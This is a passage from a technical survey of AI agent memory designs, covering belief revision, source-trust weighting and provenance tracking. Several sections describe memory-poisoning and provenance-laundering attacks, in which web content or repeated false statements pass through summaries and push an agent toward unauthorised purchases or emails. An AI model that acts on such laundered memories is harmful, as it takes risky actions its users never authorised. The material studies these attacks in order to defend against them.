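When the agent leaves, TRACE saves the part of the shared state that the agent may see. When it returns, TRACE applies the changes made since then and removes records that are recorded as replaced or revoked. A model then searches for less obvious conflicts, using the two-stage method described earlier. Each remaining record must also be current, apply to the task, have a recorded source, and be one the agent is authorised to see. Doyle's system checked only whether a belief had a valid reason, whereas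 TRACE also checks who wants to use the belief and for what.

TRACE then selects records that cover the agent's unfinished duties, such as arranging the pickup. If it can't cover the important duties, it blocks the return or starts the agent from scratch. It restores one of the agent's private memories only if the shared record behind it has survived.

The test used return episodes in which the agent's old memory was still right half the time and outdated the other half. Across three models, TRACE made 92.6–98.3% of the valid information available and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the outdated information. Restoring all the old memory worked perfectly when it was still right and failed completely when it was outdated. Starting from an empty memory rejected all the outdated information but kept none of the valid information. It still led to slightly more correct final answers than TRACE with two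 of the three models, for instance 96.4% against 94.3% with Qwen3.5-122B. TRACE therefore mainly improves continuity, by keeping information that is still valid.

TRACE had a large advantage on STALE's propagated conflicts, but no consistent advantage on a different benchmark where teammates stated replacements explicitly. With Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers' own reconstruction of MemTX scored 30.0% on the propagated conflicts, about 22 points below TRACE. MemTX can follow only the links it has, and in STALE nobody states them. TRACE's search becomes harder as the absence lengthens. In a smaller test, its score fell from 73.3% at the shortest absence to 43.3% at the longest, while its token use doubled.

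### How much of a cascade needs repair

These designs react differently on Wednesday, when the holder revokes K1 but K2 is still valid. The table covers the case where "L passes" is linked to both keys.

| Design | "L passes" | "The agent may publish S" |
|---|---|---|
| PACMI | Needs verification | Historical only, if the link is "used-by" |
| StateMem | Marked; the answering model recalculates | The same |
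| MemoRepair | Withdrawn, then rebuilt from K2 if worth the cost | Withdrawn, then rebuilt after L |
| MemTX, if the agent revokes "K1 valid" | Revoked; the agent must conclude it again | The same |
| TRACE, if the agent returns on Wednesday | Kept if the model sees that K2 is enough | The same |

Unlike Doyle's system, none of them leaves both records alone automatically. MemTX would also log a release that went out on Tuesday as a leaked effect, although the release was right at the time. MemTX's cascade treats a revoked record as wrong from the start, so it suits revisions better than updates.

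Other recent designs check for remaining support, some more strictly than others. The protocol in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) restores an affected belief only after deriving it again from reasons that don't depend on the faulty premise, directly or indirectly. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) keeps a record if it has independent support and repeats only the affected steps. According to *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026), that method skips any record with at least one untouched source, so it fails when a conclusion needs all of its sources. On Thursday, the method would keep the permission to publish S because of the scan of C alone.

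Chae and colleagues also measured how much of a cascade needs repair. In their simulations, an agent received 24 facts about companies and ports, six of them wrong, and drew yes-or-no conclusions that built on one another. Each wrong fact was corrected 20 steps after it arrived. With DeepSeek as the agent, 2,630 conclusions depended on the corrected facts, but only 682 of them, about a quarter, had become wrong.

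They then asked a model to record only the sources that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, these links reached about half of the dependent conclusions but 95–100% of the wrong ones. A random selection with as many correct and as many incorrect links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones.

The selective links work because they nearly always include a *certificate*, a set of sources that is enough to guarantee the conclusion whatever the others turn out to be. For "L passes", K2 alone is a certificate. If the store links L only to K2, revoking K1 on Wednesday correctly leaves L unchanged. When K2 fails on Thursday, the agent withdraws L and recalculates it from both keys. A certificate is very close to Doyle's supporting justification. Chae and colleagues prove that the method keeps every conclusion correct, given the facts currently in memory, provided that the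 dependencies don't change, each calculation is right, and each repair consults all the sources the rule requires, including those without a stored link.

The agent therefore still needs the rule "K1 or K2" somewhere. In these simulations, the model that chose the links also saw the rule, but free-text conclusions rarely come with one. The method cut repeated derivations by about half but didn't save computation overall. With DeepSeek, choosing the links took about 100,000 tokens per episode and saved about 2,500. The method would save computation only where deriving a conclusion again takes far more work than answering a short yes-or-no question.

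These findings change how to read MemoRepair's results, because Zhao and colleagues count every affected item that stays available as a leak. By that measure, the selective links would leak 44–45% of the cascade, even though they led to the repair of 97–100% of the wrong conclusions. However, the saving from selective repair depends on backup evidence. On a public benchmark where each answer depends on a chain of lookups, Chae and colleagues found that 94–100% of the affected intermediate results changed, so almost the whole cascade needed repair.

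## Nous and BeliefMem: weighing sources that disagree

The repairs described so far start once the agent has learned which fact failed. On Friday it doesn't know, because the holder's list shows K2 as revoked, a colleague writes that K2 is fine again, and either could be wrong. The AGM success postulate would make the agent accept the colleague's message because it is newer. De Kleer's system would keep both possibilities open without weighing them. Two designs from 2026, BeliefMem and Nous, attach numbers to the conflicting statements.

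### An API that may be down or only busy

Suppose an agent's calls to an online service, API X, keep timing out. The service may be down, or it may be limiting how often the agent can call it. Most memory systems would save one conclusion, "API X failed". The agent then avoids X and never makes the call that would prove the record wrong. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error.

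Their design, BeliefMem, stores both explanations as candidates for one attribute, the status of X, and gives each its own confidence p. A language model reads each observation, extracts the conclusions it supports and rates the strength of the evidence, Δ, from 0 to 1. The software then applies three rules:

1. A new candidate enters with p equal to Δ, but never below 0.7 or above 0.9.
2. When an observation supports a stored candidate, p rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), with a ceiling of 0.99.
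3. When an observation supports a rival candidate for the same attribute, p drops to 0.25, and the software archives the old value.

The formula in rule 2, known as noisy-OR, takes 1 − p as the chance that all the evidence so far is misleading. If "rate-limited" has a confidence of 0.7 and new evidence for it has strength 0.5, the confidence rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The formula treats observations as independent, so three timeouts with a single cause count as three pieces of evidence. The confidences of rival candidates don't have to add up to 1. Liao and colleagues chose this because new explanations can appear at any time, and adding one shouldn't weaken a well-supported candidate.

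BeliefMem ranks records for retrieval by multiplying each one's relevance by λ^τ, where τ is the time since its last update and λ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. Age lowers a record's rank but not its confidence. The agent receives up to four candidates per attribute with their confidence values, so it can see that X may only be rate-limited and try it again.

Rule 3 strongly favours the newest statement. If the store holds "K2 is revoked" at 0.9, Friday's remark cuts that to 0.25 and is itself stored at 0.7 or more, however weak the model judged the remark to be. The agent still sees both candidates, but the numbers don't depend on who said what. Taken literally, the rule also works badly for the API example, because every timeout supports both explanations and each would lower the other's number.

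Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The LoCoMo score, F1, measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 (GPT-4o-mini) | ALFWorld, tasks completed (Qwen3-Next-80B) |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| BeliefMem, candidates shown without their numbers | 28.5 | 51.8% |
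| BeliefMem, only the likeliest candidate kept | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Mem0, run by Liao and colleagues | 35.2 | 39.8% |
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 54.0% |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from showing the agent the alternatives, and adding the numbers helped less. The version that kept only one candidate doesn't represent ordinary memory systems well, since it scored well below Mem0, which also stores single conclusions. Mem0's developers reported 41.0 for their own system on LoCoMo, which would leave BeliefMem only a narrow lead.

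### Updating by reliability

Nous, which Singh (2026) describes in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, stores one probability distribution for each attribute of a person or thing. For someone's employer, it might hold Sarvam AI at 87%, Google at 8% and "unknown" at 5%. Nous uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution with each new report, which has a reliability r between 0 and 1. It multiplies the probability of the reported value by r and that of every other value by (1 − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of candidate values, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

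The software also stores each change with its date, the supporting text and a measure of surprise, calculated as −log₂ of the reported value's previous probability, so a developer can trace how a belief developed. Without new evidence, a belief's probabilities drift back towards being equal, but this never happened in Singh's LoCoMo tests.

To test whether the calculation helped, Singh replaced it with *last write wins*, where the newest value overwrites the old one. On 385 questions from three LoCoMo conversations, this rule did about as well as the full system. A grading model accepted 72.5% of the rule's answers and 69.6% of the full system's, and their F1 scores were 36.3 and 36.8 respectively.

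LoCoMo's speakers rarely contradict themselves, so the newest statement is usually right. Nous also had no information about how reliable each source was, so it gave every report the same reliability r and mostly followed whichever value was recent or frequent. In a simulation without a language model, Nous scored 67.1 with a fixed r, while last write wins scored 73.5. When r matched each source's true reliability, Nous scored 100 and last write wins scored 74.3.

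Singh's comparison with other systems is less reliable. It puts Nous 39 points ahead of A-MEM on questions about time, but Singh and Liao et al. match the same four published A-MEM scores to different question types. If Liao et al. matched them correctly, the lead is about 5 points.

### Estimating reliability from wording

Singh then had a model estimate r from how people phrase their statements. Words such as "maybe" lower r, and words such as "confirmed" raise it. The average r was 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. The next test had 60 short scenarios in which people made true and false statements about something that might change. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each method identified the current value.

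| Scenario | Last write wins | Model reads every statement | Most frequent value | Nous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, false remarks | 42 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable statements | 25 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False statements confident, true ones hedged | 42 | 17 | 50 | 0 |

Without the last row, Nous averaged 100 and last write wins averaged 67. Singh wrote the first four kinds of scenario so that confident statements tended to be true, and Nous got every answer wrong where they tended to be false. Nous therefore has an advantage only when sources contradict each other and its estimate of r tracks which of them is right.

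Confidence is a particularly poor guide to whether a fact is out of date. A colleague who checked the holder's list on Wednesday, before K2 was revoked, could sincerely say on Friday that K2 is definitely valid.

### A limit set by the source

Wording is also easy to fake. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, and the model rated them 0.96. Nous therefore limits r by the trust that the developer assigns to the channel through which a statement arrives:

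r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Hedged wording can lower the reliability of a trusted source, but confident wording cannot raise that of an untrusted one.

Suppose the holder's list has left the agent 95% sure that K2 is revoked and 5% sure that it is valid. The colleague then writes, "K2 is definitely fine again", and the model rates the wording 0.9. Without a limit, "revoked" gets 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and "valid" gets 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. After rescaling, the agent is 68% sure (0.095/0.140) that K2 is revoked, so it still believes the list. The table shows what happens if the colleague repeats the remark.

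| Rule | After one remark | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| BeliefMem (confidence in revoked / valid) | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.99 | 0.25 / 0.99 |
| Nous, wording only (r = 0.9) | 68% revoked | 19% | 0% |
| Nous, trust in chat 0.6 | 93% revoked | 89% | 25% |
| Nous, trust in chat 0.5 | 95% revoked | 95% | 95% |
| Nous, trust in chat 0.4 | 97% revoked | 98% | 99.9% |

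With two candidate values, each report multiplies the odds in favour of what it asserts by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 that factor is 1, so the remark has no effect however often the colleague repeats it. At 0.6 the factor is 1.5, and the eighth repetition outweighs the list. Consistent with this, fifty false statements from a channel with trust 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted statements in Singh's simulations. They always overturned it under last write wins, a majority count or trust based on wording alone. The protection held up to a channel trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

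When a source's trust is below 0.5, its report makes the agent surer of the opposite, as the last row shows. If a little-known website correctly reported that K1 was revoked, the agent would become more confident in K1. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memories, stresses that a trust label describes the channel and not the truth of the content, so an untrusted record may well be accurate. Singh found that accuracy on the contradiction scenarios fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a channel with trust 0.3. A designer could reduce the damage by never letting r fall below 1/n, the point at which a report has no effect. Untrusted reports would then be ignored, and the flood of false statements would still fail.

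Bayes' rule in this form also counts ten remarks from one colleague as if they came from ten independent sources. Ordinary software errors can cause similar overcounting. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of a deployed memory counted a supporting record twice whenever the model listed it twice while merging notes.

The formula also does not distinguish a revision from an update. If the holder really does reinstate K2 on Saturday and the agent reads this on the list, with r = 0.95, its belief in "revoked" falls from 95% to exactly 50%, although each reading was correct when it was made. Nous handled the real changes in Singh's scenarios correctly, but a strongly held belief can take several reports to change. Attaching a date to each fact, the remedy already suggested for the AGM theory, would avoid the problem.

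### Labels lost in summaries

The limit works only if the memory still records where a statement came from. In another of Singh's tests, false statements passed through a trusted tool and were given the tool's high trust, and the defence failed every time. The defence held when the statements kept the low trust of their original source. Singh considers tracking the original source essential but did not build it.

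Summaries make it difficult to track where a claim came from, because a summary can store "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user said it or somebody else reported it. To measure this, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories for *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that shouldn't decide the matter, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models summarised the histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Graphiti.

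In 48 of the 49 combinations, some summaries gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. In the other, the summaries omitted every claim from an unsuitable source. On average, summaries omitted 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with the right authority, and kept 17.8% with too much authority. So about two thirds of the claims they kept had too much authority.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a stored claim and a task that required it. The agents were supposed to act on the claim if the user had made it and refuse otherwise.

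| What the agent sees | Acts wrongly on an unsuitable source | Acts rightly on the user's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the text and separate label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made agents refuse good and bad claims alike. Naming the source in the sentence helped a little, and a separate label helped most. When a model assigned the labels in a full run from conversation to action, wrong actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while correct actions went from 139 to 140.

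Summaries also remove the words from which Nous estimates reliability. In an example from Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026), someone hears that Alice "was promoted", and the memory stores that she became an administrator on a specific date. Estimating r from the stored sentence would give a high value, so the software has to estimate it from the original message and save it as a number. A word list isn't enough to detect hedges. Kwon's list found 94% of negations in text by other writers, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of phrases that attribute a claim to someone, because people express doubt in many ways.

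Ordinary code can lose labels too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* describes a deployed memory in which a merging step rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of supporting records. The developers now run an automatic test that fails if the total support changes during a merge.

### Carrying the label forward

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied summaries that make content from a web page look like the user's own habit. Filtering the finished summaries for signs of outside content had no effect, because summarizing had already removed those signs. They propose that a claim should have no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the user confirms it. The platform stores the source label where the summarizing model can't change it. Before a risky action such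 as a purchase or deletion, ordinary code checks the labels of the memories that support it.

In their tests, no unauthorised risky action passed this check, and actions that users had confirmed almost always went ahead. The guarantee depends on correct labels. When the researchers removed 20% of the labels, the check still stopped every unauthorised action but allowed only 81% of the confirmed ones. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of the unauthorised actions got through.

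The rule is stricter than the provenance formulas from databases, because it treats alternative sources as if the claim needed all of them. If the user and a web page each give the same delivery address, the user's word is enough, and the page shouldn't make the address less trusted. Under this rule the agent will tend to ask the user again when it doesn't need to, which is tolerable for rare purchases but becomes tiresome in routine work.

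*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses dependency edges to carry trust labels from old records to the summaries made from them. Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the old record influenced the new one. The new record takes the label of the least trusted old record whose edge weight is above a threshold. In one test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session, then retrieved only the summary in the next and proposed sending an email. Without edges, the summary counted as trusted, and verifying its digital signature didn't change this because the agent had written it. With edges, the summary kept the document's outside label, and the software blocked the email.

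The threshold is the weak point because MemLineage treats a record as trusted if no edge is above it. Suppose, as in Ouyang and Hou's simulation, that the weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each further summary. The fifth edge then has a weight of about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove the outside label at the fifth summary. Giving every record in the context full weight prevents this but restricts far more harmless actions. Ouyang and Hou note that developers can instead treat records without a strong edge as untrusted, though this causes more false alarms.

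### Whether the numbers are probabilities

An agent's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the facts it holds at 90% are true. There is little reason to expect either design to be well calibrated. Liao and colleagues write that BeliefMem's values are "not calibrated probabilities". A language model supplies the strength of each piece of evidence, and two incompatible explanations of one timeout can both start at 0.7 or more. Nous's probabilities add up to 1, but they depend on trust levels that a developer sets by hand and on estimates based on wording, which mostly fall near one of two values.

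Liao and colleagues reply that the confidence numbers work in practice. On 211 LoCoMo questions, the true conclusion ended up with the highest confidence 87.7% of the time, while a simple count of supporting observations did not converge on it. They also planted 102 false memories in ALFWorld and gave the agent a mix of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem ranked the correct memory above the false one nearly twice as often as a memory that stores single conclusions.

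That is a fair reply if the agent only needs to choose between candidates, but deciding whether to act on the best one also requires accurate confidence levels. In the earlier example of checking costs, a check cost 1 unit and was right 95% of the time, and declining cost 10. Suppose a bad release costs 20. If the chance that the permission to publish S is out of date is 5%, the agent should publish at once, which costs 1 on average, because checking first costs 2. If the chance is 20%, it should check first, which costs 3.5, because publishing at once costs 4. An agent whose memory reported 95% confidence when 80% was correct would rank its records correctly but publish when it should check.

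Developers can measure this error by grouping facts by their stored confidence, rechecking a sample from each group and counting how many are still true. An agent that looks up keys every day would soon have enough results, but one that remembers people's habits would have far fewer because it can seldom check them without asking.
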